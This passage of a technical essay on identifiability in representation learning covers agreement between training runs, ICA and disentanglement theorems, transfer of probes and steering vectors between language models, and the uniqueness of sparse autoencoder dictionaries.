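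The agreement is also small. With ten neighbours and 256 images, the median overlap between vision and language models was 0.091, less than one neighbour in ten. With 16,384 images it was 0.0085. Part of this fall is expected, because the ten nearest inputs are closer in a larger set, so matching them requires agreement on finer distinctions. The overlap rose relative to chance, from about 2 times the chance value to about 14 times. Under the same test, the overlap between Pythia-410M models that differed only in their seed hardly changed with the number of images, which suggests that they share fine distinctions that vision and language models mostly don't share with each other.

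### A theory for finite data and imperfect training

Exact identifiability theorems can't account for most of these measurements. Patrik Reizinger, Randall Balestriero, David Klindt and Wieland Brendel discussed this gap in a 2025 position paper on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by recognising that two altered images come from the same original. They argue that identifiability theory offers the best available explanation of why separately trained networks resemble each other, but that it hardly addresses finite samples, initial weights, or training runs that stop short of the optimum.

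The paper calls for an extension of identifiability theory, to be named singular identifiability theory after a similar extension of statistical learning theory. It would cover the course of training, the effects of sample size, batch size and data diversity, and the biases built into architectures and optimisers. So far it is a research programme without theorems of its own. The paper also suggests that models trained with different objectives look alike because many of those objectives are forms of cross-entropy. This can only be part of the explanation, because two classifiers can have almost the same cross-entropy and very different embeddings.

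The result about weight decay in linear autoencoders is a small example of what such a theory might contain. Shi and colleagues provide another, about the amount of data. They studied an idealised model with only 256 possible inputs, in which two learners had different contrastive objectives. With unlimited data, both learners must rank all the distances between inputs in the same order. The researchers calculated in advance that 90% of pairs of learners would agree exactly on eight chosen inputs after about 14 billion training examples. In the experiment, none of the 96 pairs agreed after 268 million examples, and 94 did after 17 billion.

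## Does agreement between runs show that the features are the true ones?

Even if every run ended with the same representation, that representation might not match the hidden variables that produced the data. Nelson and colleagues study whether it does by comparing each run's representation with those variables instead of with another run's representation.

Their Definition 2 assumes that the world first draws a vector u of D hidden variables, or factors, such as the position and size of an object, and then produces an input x from u. It also assumes that almost every x has a single most likely u, written u(x). The combination (P, Θ, ℒ, F) ε-nearly identifies the structure u up to H if, for every minimiser θ, some h in H satisfies

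‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε.

This is structural near-identifiability, and it implies the statistical kind. Suppose it holds with error δ, and let h and h′ be the maps that bring two minimisers' representations, f and f′, within δ of u. We can get from f′ to f by way of the truth, applying h′ and then the inverse of h:

‖f − h⁻¹∘h′∘f′‖ ≤ C (‖h∘f − u‖ + ‖u − h′∘f′‖) ≤ 2Cδ.

Here C is the largest factor by which any map in H stretches distances. For rigid maps and signed permutations C is 1, so two runs that are each within 0.1 of the truth are within 0.2 of each other. A finite C rules out runs on a different scale from u, although Nelson and colleagues explain C as an allowance for such runs. If H contains a map that doubles all distances, it also contains maps that multiply them by 4, 8 and so on, so C cannot be finite. For linear maps, the implication is therefore guaranteed only when δ is zero.

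Disagreement between runs is evidence that at least one of them is wrong. If two perfectly trained runs stay more than 0.2 apart under every rigid map, they can't both be within 0.1 of the true features. But runs can agree and all be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that their features are the true ones.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², every perfect run produced y = x − 1/6, which has a slope of 1. The slope of the true curve rises from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, and the line misses the curve by 1/6 at both ends. If x ranged from 0 to 2 instead, every perfect run would produce y = 2x − 2/3. The curve is the same in both cases, so the slope on which the runs agree depends partly on which data we collected. Nelson and colleagues add that the runs do identify something about the world, namely the straight line nearest to the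 curve.

Different runs can learn the same wrong features even if each reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Suppose that two independent factors s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1, produce the data by x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂. A linear autoencoder is trained on these data, with the constraints that its decoder has perpendicular unit columns and its latents are uncorrelated. Every run that reconstructs the data perfectly then has the latents 2.12(s₁ + s₂) and 0.71(s₁ − s₂), up to order and sign. The runs agree on each coordinate and lose no information, but each coordinate mixes the two factors.

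Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data from two Gaussian factors using a close approximation to the spiral twist described earlier. They started a nonlinear variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that also pushes its latents towards a fixed distribution) at the true encoder and decoder, but training moved it to a plain rotation of the data. Separate runs with the same bias towards simple maps would presumably agree with one another and all fail to recover the twist.

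Agreement between runs implies correctness if the truth is itself a possible result of perfect training. If some minimiser has the representation u, then Definition 1 applies to that minimiser and any other, so every run matches u to within ε. The straight-line model doesn't meet this condition because it contains no curves. The autoencoder doesn't meet it because a decoder that turned s₁ and s₂ into the data would have the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), which aren't perpendicular.

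### Why independent factors are not enough

Allowing any encoder and decoder ensures that the true representation is a possible result, but it also makes many wrong ones possible, and the runs no longer agree. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a strong version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates responds to only one factor. They showed that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

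For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such map converts each factor to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. It moves the point (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82). The new pair is still independent and evenly spread, but changing either old factor changes both new ones. As with the warped autoencoder earlier, a generator can undo the map, so a method that uses only the data can't determine which pair is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not help.

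Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the idea to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For example, given people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together contain all the original information. We could do the same starting from weight, or from the sum of height and weight, so independence doesn't favour any of these starting points.

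Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods designed to disentangle factors, on seven datasets with known factors. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, the method and its regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. If the runs had matched up to reordering and sign changes, different seeds would have had essentially the same score, so these methods did not even learn consistent features. The researchers also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels for the true factors.

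The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and real ones may have more structure. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, one has to add an assumption that rules out the wrong representations but not the true one.

### When the world itself is nearly isometric

Nelson and colleagues assume that the process that generates the data satisfies the same condition as the decoders in Theorem 1. In their Theorem 3, the data are x = g(u), where g is smooth, one-to-one and locally (1+δ)-bi-Lipschitz. The theorem assumes that the factors in u are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. It also assumes that the autoencoder's decoder is nearly isometric, that the autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the true process. Under these assumptions, the encoder recovers u up to a rigid map, with the same error bound as in Theorem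 1, except that L is now the larger of the distortions of g and the decoder. Applying whitening and ICA to the encoder's output recovers the factors up to order and sign, with a larger error.

The proof treats the true solution as one more training run, with the inverse of g as the encoder and g as the decoder. Together they reconstruct every input perfectly. Theorem 1 then bounds the distance between this ideal run and any real one. Real runs can agree with each other without perfect reconstruction, but the comparison with the ideal run requires it, because otherwise the two runs would have different outputs.

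The ICA step also assumes that ICA would return the true factors if applied to them directly. Nelson and colleagues define ICA as maximising a total score, but the maximum may not be at the true factors even when they are non-Gaussian. In the earlier example of the square, kurtosis is lowest along the true axes, so maximising a fourth-power score selects the diagonals, and every run would agree on (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Minimising the score would recover the factors. Buchholz and Schölkopf allow for both cases in their theorems.

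Nelson and colleagues give the example of an isometric process in which a white square slides across a black image. When the square takes a small step to the right, a thin strip of pixels in front of it turns white and an equal strip behind it turns black. The area of these strips depends on the size of the step and the height of the square, but not on its position. Equal steps therefore change the image by equal amounts everywhere, which makes the process isometric up to a fixed scale. For this to hold strictly, the images need a slight blur, because the rate of change is infinite when the edges are perfectly sharp.

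The square can also vary in size. Growing pushes both side edges outwards, while sliding moves one outwards and the other inwards, so the two changes are perpendicular in the space of images. However, both change the image more when the square is large, because its edges are longer. If the largest square is twice as wide as the smallest, the rates of change differ by a factor of 1.41, and δ is about 0.19 even with the best overall scale. For that value, Theorem 3 allows an error of more than one and a half diameters, so it guarantees nothing about a world with a single square of varying size. If the square can shrink to a point, no finite δ exists.

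Photographs probably depart much further from isometry. For example, a smile changes the pixels more in bright light than in the dark, so no fixed scale for the smile fits both conditions. The theorem is better evidence that a property like near-isometry could make features true than that any particular network's features are true.

### Isometry on average

Buchholz and Schölkopf require only that the generating function be nearly isometric on average. At each point of the factor space, they measure how far the function's Jacobian is from the nearest rotation, do the same for the inverse function, and combine these distances into an average Θ. The nearest rotation may differ from point to point. They then use a result from elasticity theory. If every small piece of a solid body has undergone little more than a rotation, the whole body has too, because pieces that turned by different amounts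 would have to stretch where they meet.

This leads to a bound on the recovered factors. Up to a rotation and a shift, they differ from the true ones by an average error proportional to Θ. ICA then removes the rotation. If we pair each recovered coordinate with a factor and average the absolute correlations, the result is at least

1 − CΘ²,

provided that Θ is small enough. Halving Θ cuts the possible shortfall by a factor of four. A small region in which the process stretches strongly barely affects Θ, although it could make the δ of Theorem 3 huge. In exchange, the bound says nothing about the worst inputs.

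The guarantee holds only for the decoder whose inverse is closest to isometric on average, out of all the decoders that could have produced the data. Buchholz and Schölkopf acknowledge that finding this decoder is a hard optimisation problem, and that other decoders with the same data distribution can be arbitrarily wrong. Nelson and colleagues instead assume that every minimiser has a nearly isometric decoder. Either theorem would apply to ordinary training only if that training strongly favoured such decoders.

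The average-case theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the surface on which the data lie. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that, by a theorem John Nash proved in 1954, local isometries can approximate any such surface as closely as we like. With noisy or limited data, an isometric decoder could therefore follow the wrong surface. They suggest adding a penalty on sharp bends to prevent this.

### Extra information about each input

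Other researchers leave the generating function almost unrestricted and use additional information about the inputs. For example, the data may fall into known segments, such as successive stretches of a recording, with factors that are independent within each segment but whose distributions change between segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 2020 proof by Khemakhem and colleagues as the strongest result for such data.

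For example, if two Gaussian factors have equal variances, the twist leaves their distribution unchanged. But in a segment where one factor varies twice as much as the other, the same twist changes the distribution, so it can be detected. A wrong representation would go undetected only if it matched the distribution in every segment.

The simplest proof closely resembles the softmax proof. The logarithm of the probability density of x in segment t contains a term for how the generating function stretches space, which is the same in every segment. Subtracting the log-density in a reference segment cancels it, and what remains is

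Σᵢ (λₜᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ),

where λₜᵢ describes the distribution of factor i in segment t, and qᵢ is a fixed function of that factor. Two models with the same data distributions must agree on these sums. If there are more segments than factors, and their distributions differ enough, the functions qᵢ(sᵢ) in the two models must be linearly related. ICA can then separate them. In simple cases qᵢ is the square of the factor, so the method recovers its size but not its sign. The segment number can be any observed label that changes the distributions, such as the person or country from which the data came.

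Zimmermann and colleagues showed in 2021 that contrastive learning can recover factors up to a rotation. They assume that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that two views of the same thing differ by noise with no preferred direction. The chance that two inputs form a pair then depends only on the distance between their factors, so the pairs reveal those distances. Nelson and colleagues object that nobody can check the noise assumption without knowing the factors. The assumption would fail, for instance, if the two views were crops of one photograph, because cropping changes an object's position much more than its colour.

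For ordinary classification, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the factors of each class form a round cluster on a sphere. The density of class c at a point z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where v_c is the centre of the cluster and κ determines how tight it is. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class c given z is a softmax of κ v_c·z, which has the same form as the softmax model with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembedding. The true factors are therefore again a possible result of training, and with enough well-spread classes, every minimiser's embedding is a linear function of z.

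In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned embedding explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. It explained 82% with 20 factors, and only 66% with five factors when the clusters were much tighter. The researchers attribute the 66% result to samples crowding around the cluster centres. Tighter clusters also make the labels more certain, and we saw that classifiers with nearly certain labels can have almost equal losses but very different embeddings.

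They also trained classifiers on standard image datasets with known factors, using only the object's category as the label, and then linearly predicted other factors from the networks' 512-dimensional representations. For object size in one dataset, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.99, compared with 0.21 when predicting from the raw pixels. For vertical position in photographs of a real robot arm, it was 0.71, compared with 0.44. These factors are much easier to predict from the representation than from the pixels, even though the labels didn't include them. The tests excluded periodic factors such as orientation, and accurate linear prediction doesn't mean that any single coordinate matches a factor.

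### Tests on images with known factors

Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA makes single coordinates match the true factors. They trained ordinary autoencoders on four datasets, varying only the weight decay, and applied ICA to the latents. One of the datasets, MPI3D, consists of photographs of a robot arm, and the other three are computer-generated. They used three scores, of which they consider compactness the least important:

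- Modularity is high if each latent encodes only one factor.
- Explicitness is high if the latents together contain all the information about the factors.
- Compactness is high if only one latent encodes each factor.

Averaged over the datasets, the autoencoder with ICA scored higher than beta-VAE, a well-known method designed for disentanglement, on modularity (0.65 against 0.59), slightly higher on explicitness (0.83 against 0.81) and clearly lower on compactness (0.40 against 0.55). The modularity scores differ considerably between datasets. QLAE, in the last column, is an autoencoder that restricts each latent to a limited set of values.

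| Dataset | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | Beta-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

ICA greatly improved modularity on the three computer-generated datasets, which supports the idea that a rotation was hiding the factors. It made practically no difference on the real photographs. The paper's abstract describes the results as state-of-the-art, but its appendix includes QLAE, whose modularity averages 0.76. ICA also can't have caused the rise in explicitness from 0.76 for the plain autoencoder, because a rotation neither adds nor removes information. In the appendix, explicitness is the same before and after ICA on every dataset.

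The researchers chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point using the true factors, as earlier work on these datasets had done. The scores therefore show that a good model exists among those trained, but someone without labels might not find it. They also skipped whitening, because the autoencoders had twice as many latents as there were factors and the unused latents would have contributed only noise. The datasets don't meet the conditions of Theorem 3, because some factors, such as object category, are discrete, which leaves gaps in the factor space. The experiment is good evidence that ICA helps on simple synthetic images, but it doesn't test the theorem's conditions.

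### A test on microscope images

In drug research, laboratories photograph cells after switching off a gene and look for differences from untreated cells. The images also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between microscopes or the plates that hold the cells. Nelson and colleagues asked whether ICA separates biological from technical variation in OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on such images.

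The researchers trained decision trees to tell treated from untreated cells and tested them on plates not used in training. A decision tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so its accuracy depends on the choice of axes even when the information is the same. They compared the original vectors with whitened vectors that were unrotated, rotated by ICA or rotated at random. The randomly rotated vectors are a useful control because they contain exactly the same information as the other two whitened versions.

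The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a treated image above an untreated one, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six genes, it was 0.690 for the original vectors, 0.717 after whitening, 0.733 after whitening and ICA, and 0.703 after whitening and a random rotation. ICA had the highest score for every gene. Since it beat the random rotation each time, its axes suit this task better than arbitrary ones. The gain over whitening alone was small, and only 0.004 for one gene.

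This is weaker evidence of correctness than the tests on synthetic images. Nobody knows the true factors behind the cell images, so a higher score shows only that the coordinates are useful for detecting treated cells. Coordinates that mix several biological processes could also be useful for this. Theorem 3 doesn't apply, because a masked autoencoder can't reconstruct the hidden parts of an image exactly. The experiment also used a single trained network, so it doesn't show whether another run would have produced the same axes.

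### What if there are no true factors?

Definition 2 assumes that the data have a true u, which is a substantial assumption outside computer-generated images. We can describe the colour of a surface by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Each description determines the other, and either could generate the same photographs. It's hard to say which set of factors is the true one, and harder to name the true factors of a newspaper article. If no set is more correct than the others, a network can't succeed or fail at recovering the true factors.

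Factors that we can change separately are arguably better candidates for the true ones. Someone can move a lamp without moving the chair it lights, and a biologist can switch off one gene. But this argument depends on interventions in the world, which agreement between training runs can't replace.

Nelson and colleagues separate the two kinds of identifiability partly so that researchers can study consistency without assuming true factors. If every perfect run produces the same representation, that representation is determined by the data, the architecture and the loss, and findings about it don't depend on the random seed. Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly argue that interpreting quantities a model leaves undetermined seems futile. These are good reasons to want consistency even if correctness is unattainable or undefined.

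The reply supports only claims about what a certain kind of training produces from certain data. If ten language models all develop a coordinate that separates formal from informal text, we may conclude that training such models on such a corpus reliably produces this distinction. We would need evidence about people to conclude that formality is one of the factors from which they compose sentences, because models trained on the same corpus share its gaps and biases.

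## Which claims about a model's features survive retraining?

A finding about what a certain kind of training produces has to hold in another run. Whether it does depends on the kind of claim and on how the two runs can differ. The table lists the transformations under which each claim still holds, assuming that the two runs match exactly up to some transformation.

| Claim about one run | Transformations that preserve it | What differs in the other run |
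|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read French from the layer. | Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | The probe's weights |
| The steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are parallel. | Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | The direction of both steps |
| The directions for French and for politeness are perpendicular. | Rotations, reflections and shifts | Both directions |
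| One text's vector is closer to a second text's than to a third's. | Rotations, reflections and shifts | Nothing |
| Some coordinate responds only to French. | Reordering and sign flips | The coordinate's number and sign |
| Coordinate 12 responds only to French. | None that move coordinate 12 | Nothing |

The softmax theorem guarantees only a linear map between the last layers of two language models, so it supports claims about probes and parallel steps, but not about angles, distances or single coordinates.

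### Probes and steering vectors transform differently

A linear probe computes a score w·f(x) + b and reports French if the score is positive. Suppose that a second run has the representation f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A. Then

w·f(x) + b = w·A⁻¹f′(x) + b = (A⁻ᵀw)·f′(x) + b,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. A probe with weights A⁻ᵀw and the same b gives exactly the same score in the second run for every input, so it loses no accuracy.

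Researchers add a steering vector v to a representation f(x) to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it answer in French. In the second run, where the representation is A f(x), the matching change is A(f(x) + v) − A f(x) = Av. The steering vector is therefore multiplied by A, whereas a probe's weights w are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ. Steering changes the probe's score by the same amount in both runs, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v.

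If A = diag(1, 3), which triples the second coordinate, a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/3), while a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). The probe and the steering vector had the same direction in the first run, but in the second their cosine similarity is only 0.6. A rotation would have kept their directions the same, because a rotation matrix equals its own inverse transpose.

The same matrix shows why claims about angles need a rigid map. It sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Their length also grows from 1.41 to 3.16. If these were the directions for French and politeness, someone looking at the first run might conclude that the two are unrelated in the model. In the other run, the directions would be 143 degrees apart. Whitening both runs first avoids this problem because the map between them is then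 only a rotation or reflection.

The method used to compute a direction also matters. A common method subtracts the average vector of other texts from the average vector of French texts, and uses the difference Δ for both reading and steering. In the second run, this method gives AΔ, which is correct for steering but generally wrong for a probe. Two runs can therefore be exactly linearly equivalent while their mean-difference probes rank texts differently. The Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance within each class, avoids this problem. The second run's covariance is AΣAᵀ, so its discriminant is A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, which gives the correct probe weights. Most trained probes include a penalty on large weights, which makes them depend partly on lengths again.

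Steering in a hidden layer may also have different effects in two runs, even if every probe carries over perfectly. Identifiability relates the runs only on vectors that the data can produce, and f(x) + v usually isn't one of them, so the later layers may respond to it differently. This can't happen at the last layer, because the logits are linear in the embedding.

### How large does a probe's margin have to be?

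When two runs match only up to an error of ε, a transferred probe's score can differ from the original by up to ‖w‖ε, as we saw when defining near-identifiability. The probe's classification depends only on the sign of the score, so it can change only for inputs with |w·f(x) + b| ≤ ‖w‖ε. The left side divided by ‖w‖ is the distance from f(x) to the probe's decision boundary, so the classification cannot change if f(x) lies more than ε from the boundary. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, scores can change by up to 0.5. An input with a score of 0.7 keeps its classification, but one with a score of 0.3 may not.

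Published errors are usually averages, which give a much weaker guarantee. Nelson and colleagues found a mean error of 0.109 latent diameters for one pair of masked autoencoders after rigid alignment. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with an error of at least 0.3 diameters is at most 0.109/0.3, or 36%. The same mean could occur if 36% of inputs were off by 0.3 diameters and the rest matched perfectly. That distribution is unlikely, but a tighter estimate needs more information than the mean.

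A small mean error can hide large errors on rare inputs, which matters most for a probe that has to catch rare behaviour. If one text in a thousand involves deception, and only those texts are a whole diameter off in the second run, they add just 0.001 diameters to the mean error, yet a transferred probe could miss all of them. The only direct check is to measure the error on examples of deception, which are scarce.

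The bound ‖w‖ε is often pessimistic, because only the part of the error along w affects the score. In 768 dimensions, the component along w of an error in a random direction is typically about 1/28 of the error's length. But if the second run encodes deception weakly or not at all, the errors on deceptive texts will point along w, and the bound may be close to the actual error in the score.

### The map between runs has to come from data

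Identifiability guarantees that a suitable map exists but doesn't specify it, so a researcher has to fit the map on inputs given to both models. With 768 dimensions, a linear map plus a shift contains 590,592 numbers. Each input provides 768 equations, so the researcher needs at least 769 inputs, and many more if the match is noisy.

The inputs used to fit a map between two models' representations don't need labels. Someone with a few labelled examples of deception could train a probe on one model, fit the map on ordinary text and transfer the probe to the other model without labelling anything new. But activations on ordinary text may hardly vary along a direction that is important for deception, and the text would then provide little information about where the map should send that direction.

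### Properties of all equivalent language models or none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models besides those that probes detect. Marconato and colleagues asked which of these patterns, if they occur in one next-token predictor, must also occur in every other predictor that assigns the same probabilities.

Their answer builds on their earlier result that an invertible linear map relates the relevant parts of two models' embeddings, even when the models have different numbers of dimensions. They find the relevant part of an embedding by removing the component perpendicular to all the differences between unembeddings.

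For example, suppose one model has embeddings (z₁, z₂, z₁²) and every unembedding has zero as its third coordinate. Another model with embeddings (z₁, z₂) can give exactly the same probabilities. A linear probe can read z₁ from both models, but it can read z₁² only from the first.

The main property they studied is relational linearity. Take a text s and append a question q, such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer, the embedding of the text with the question is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant:

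f(s, q) = B f(s) + a.

A linear probe on f(s) can then predict the model's answer before anyone asks the question. If a second model has f′ = A f, substitution gives

f′(s, q) = ABA⁻¹ f′(s) + Aa,

which has the same form. So either all models with these probabilities represent the question linearly or none do. For models whose embeddings have irrelevant parts, the theorem requires that the property not depend on those parts. Under similar conditions, the existence of a probe for the answer also carries over.

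Within the relevant part of the space, the step from the unembedding of "easy" to that of "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the second pair's in every context. Models with equal probabilities must therefore agree on which steps are parallel in this part of the space, but they may disagree outside it.

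Yet researchers regularly see parallel steps in plots of a model's main principal components. Marconato and colleagues point out that large differences in the irrelevant parts would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others. Either explanation would make real models more alike than the theorem requires.

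The theorem assumes exactly equal probabilities and a shared vocabulary. Even under those assumptions, it doesn't prove that a given property occurs, so someone still has to find it in at least one model.

### Experiments that move probes and steering vectors

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the activations of different-sized models in the same family. They trained one map in each direction and penalized the pair for failing to invert each other. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to activations mapped from Pythia-160M was about as accurate on average as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M.

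This worked even though the map was far from perfect. Feeding Pythia-70M's middle-layer activations through the map into the later layers of Pythia-160M gave a loss of 3.99, worse than either model alone (3.60 and 3.14). A probe needs only a few directions to match, but a model's later layers use many more.

Chen and colleagues used a learned map to move steering vectors between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The vectors, which change the language of a response, worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. A plausible reason is that the map learns from ordinary internet text, so it fits common languages better.

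Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared both kinds of transfer between three models from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a text with the concept above one without it, and steering by its effect at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text. The table shows what share of the target model's own performance the transferred vectors kept across all six ordered pairs of models, counting only performance above chance for probes.

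| Concept | Kept by probes | Kept by steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Questions the model can't answer | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because AUROC has a maximum value. On a scale with no maximum, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65% to 79% of their score. The probes still beat the steering vectors in nine of twelve cases, compared with eleven with AUROC.

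The experiment also confirms that probes and steering vectors need different rules. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance. When they moved Gemma's steering vectors into the other models using the rule for probes, the vectors had practically no effect.

The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker note that this poorer fit may account for part of the loss in steering. The later layers could also have added to the loss by responding differently to unfamiliar vectors, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

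Sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, yet produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma therefore has more than one direction that steers sentiment. The claim that some direction steers sentiment carried over better than any claim about where that direction points.

Other transfer methods depart from the rules derived above. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the map's constant shift to a transferred steering vector. Adding the shift is correct for an activation, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the shift should cancel. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moves steering vectors from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, using a map fitted to the unembeddings of shared tokens. Unembeddings transform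 like probes, so this map suits steering vectors only if it is close to a rotation. Most of the transferred vectors had effects similar to the originals, which suggests that the map was close enough to a rotation for those concepts.

None of these experiments compares reruns of one model. Probes should transfer at least as well between reruns, because reruns share their architecture and data. But a high average over familiar concepts would not show whether probes for rare concepts also transfer.

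### Does someone who studies one model need any of this?

When a company deploys a single trained model, its safety team wants to know whether that model deceives users, and may not care whether a retrained copy would represent deception in the same way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. On this view, a probe that reliably detects deception in the deployed model is good enough, even if it would not work on a retrained copy.

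For that narrow purpose, this seems right. The team can test the probe on the model itself, and no theorem about other runs would make that test more convincing. But developers update and replace their models, and the team then needs to know whether to move the probe to the new model, retrain it or start again. Evidence that a method works also usually comes from other models, so relying on it assumes that something carries over.

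Even a single model can have more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true, then enumerated possible explanations. Several parts of the network could each do the whole task alone, and each part was consistent with several sequences of logic gates. Two different algorithms also passed a test that intervenes on the network's internal states. The weights were fixed, so the ambiguity came from the standards for a good explanation, not from retraining. Larger networks probably allow more explanations, although stricter standards could exclude some of them.

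*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts the pragmatic view but argues that this ambiguity still matters, because explanations that fit the same observations can lead to different predictions about new inputs. The safety team needs correct predictions about those inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that evidence about a network supports a class of explanations rather than a single one.

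The *Dead Salmons* paper also shows that a claim can survive retraining without being interesting. A simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The claim that a probe can read some sentiment from BERT would therefore survive retraining, but it would also hold without any training. To show that training produced a feature, a researcher has to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one.

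Another approach is to remove some of the ambiguity before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a fixed library of concepts into the training procedure, so the outputs of every run are explained in the same terms. This avoids fitting a map between the runs' features, but two runs could still attribute the same output to different concepts in the library.

Identifiability can also help someone who studies only one model, by showing which facts about its features can affect its outputs. At the last layer, for example, the map diag(1, 3) can change the angle between two directions without changing any output, if the unembeddings change to match, so the original angle can't explain anything the model does. In hidden layers, normalisation steps restrict which changes preserve the outputs, so lengths and angles there can matter.

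## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in every run?

A layer may use many more features than it has dimensions, and no choice of axes can then give each feature its own coordinate. Researchers therefore often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector h from a trained model and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h has d entries and z has F entries, where F is usually several times d. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Some SAEs add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the activations in z, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and set the others to zero.

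A researcher can repeat an SAE analysis in two ways. The first is to retrain the SAE on the same model, so the activations stay the same and only the dictionary of directions can change. The second is to retrain the model and then fit a new SAE to its changed activations. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first.

### When is a large dictionary unique?

Here the representation is z, the list of feature activations. SAE training usually fixes every decoder direction to length one, so features can't be rescaled. They also can't change sign, because activations can't be negative. This leaves reorderings as the only allowed signed permutations. The SAE is identifiable up to reordering if, for any two perfect runs, there is a permutation P such that z′(h) = P z(h) for every h.

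When the dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions, infinitely many lists z produce the same h, so we need sparsity to single one out. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the true dictionary has three directions. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations form three rays, and we can read the dictionary off a plot. If two can be active at once, the activations fill regions of the plane, and many other dictionaries can reproduce them with two active features.

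Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general version. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K out of M "atomic" directions. Any 2K of these directions must be linearly independent by some margin, which ensures that no activation has two different K-sparse descriptions. Every combination of K features must also occur with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, any two dictionaries with this M and K that reproduce all the activations differ only in the order of their directions. Any dictionary that reproduces all the activations needs at least K active features for some inputs, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions.

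SAE training meets these conditions only loosely. Nobody knows M or K for a real model, the theorem doesn't cover dictionaries that are too large, and real reconstructions are inexact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, add that classical uniqueness results require directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which is unlikely in large language models. (They call an SAE identifiable if it recovers the true dictionary, which is structural identifiability in our terms.)

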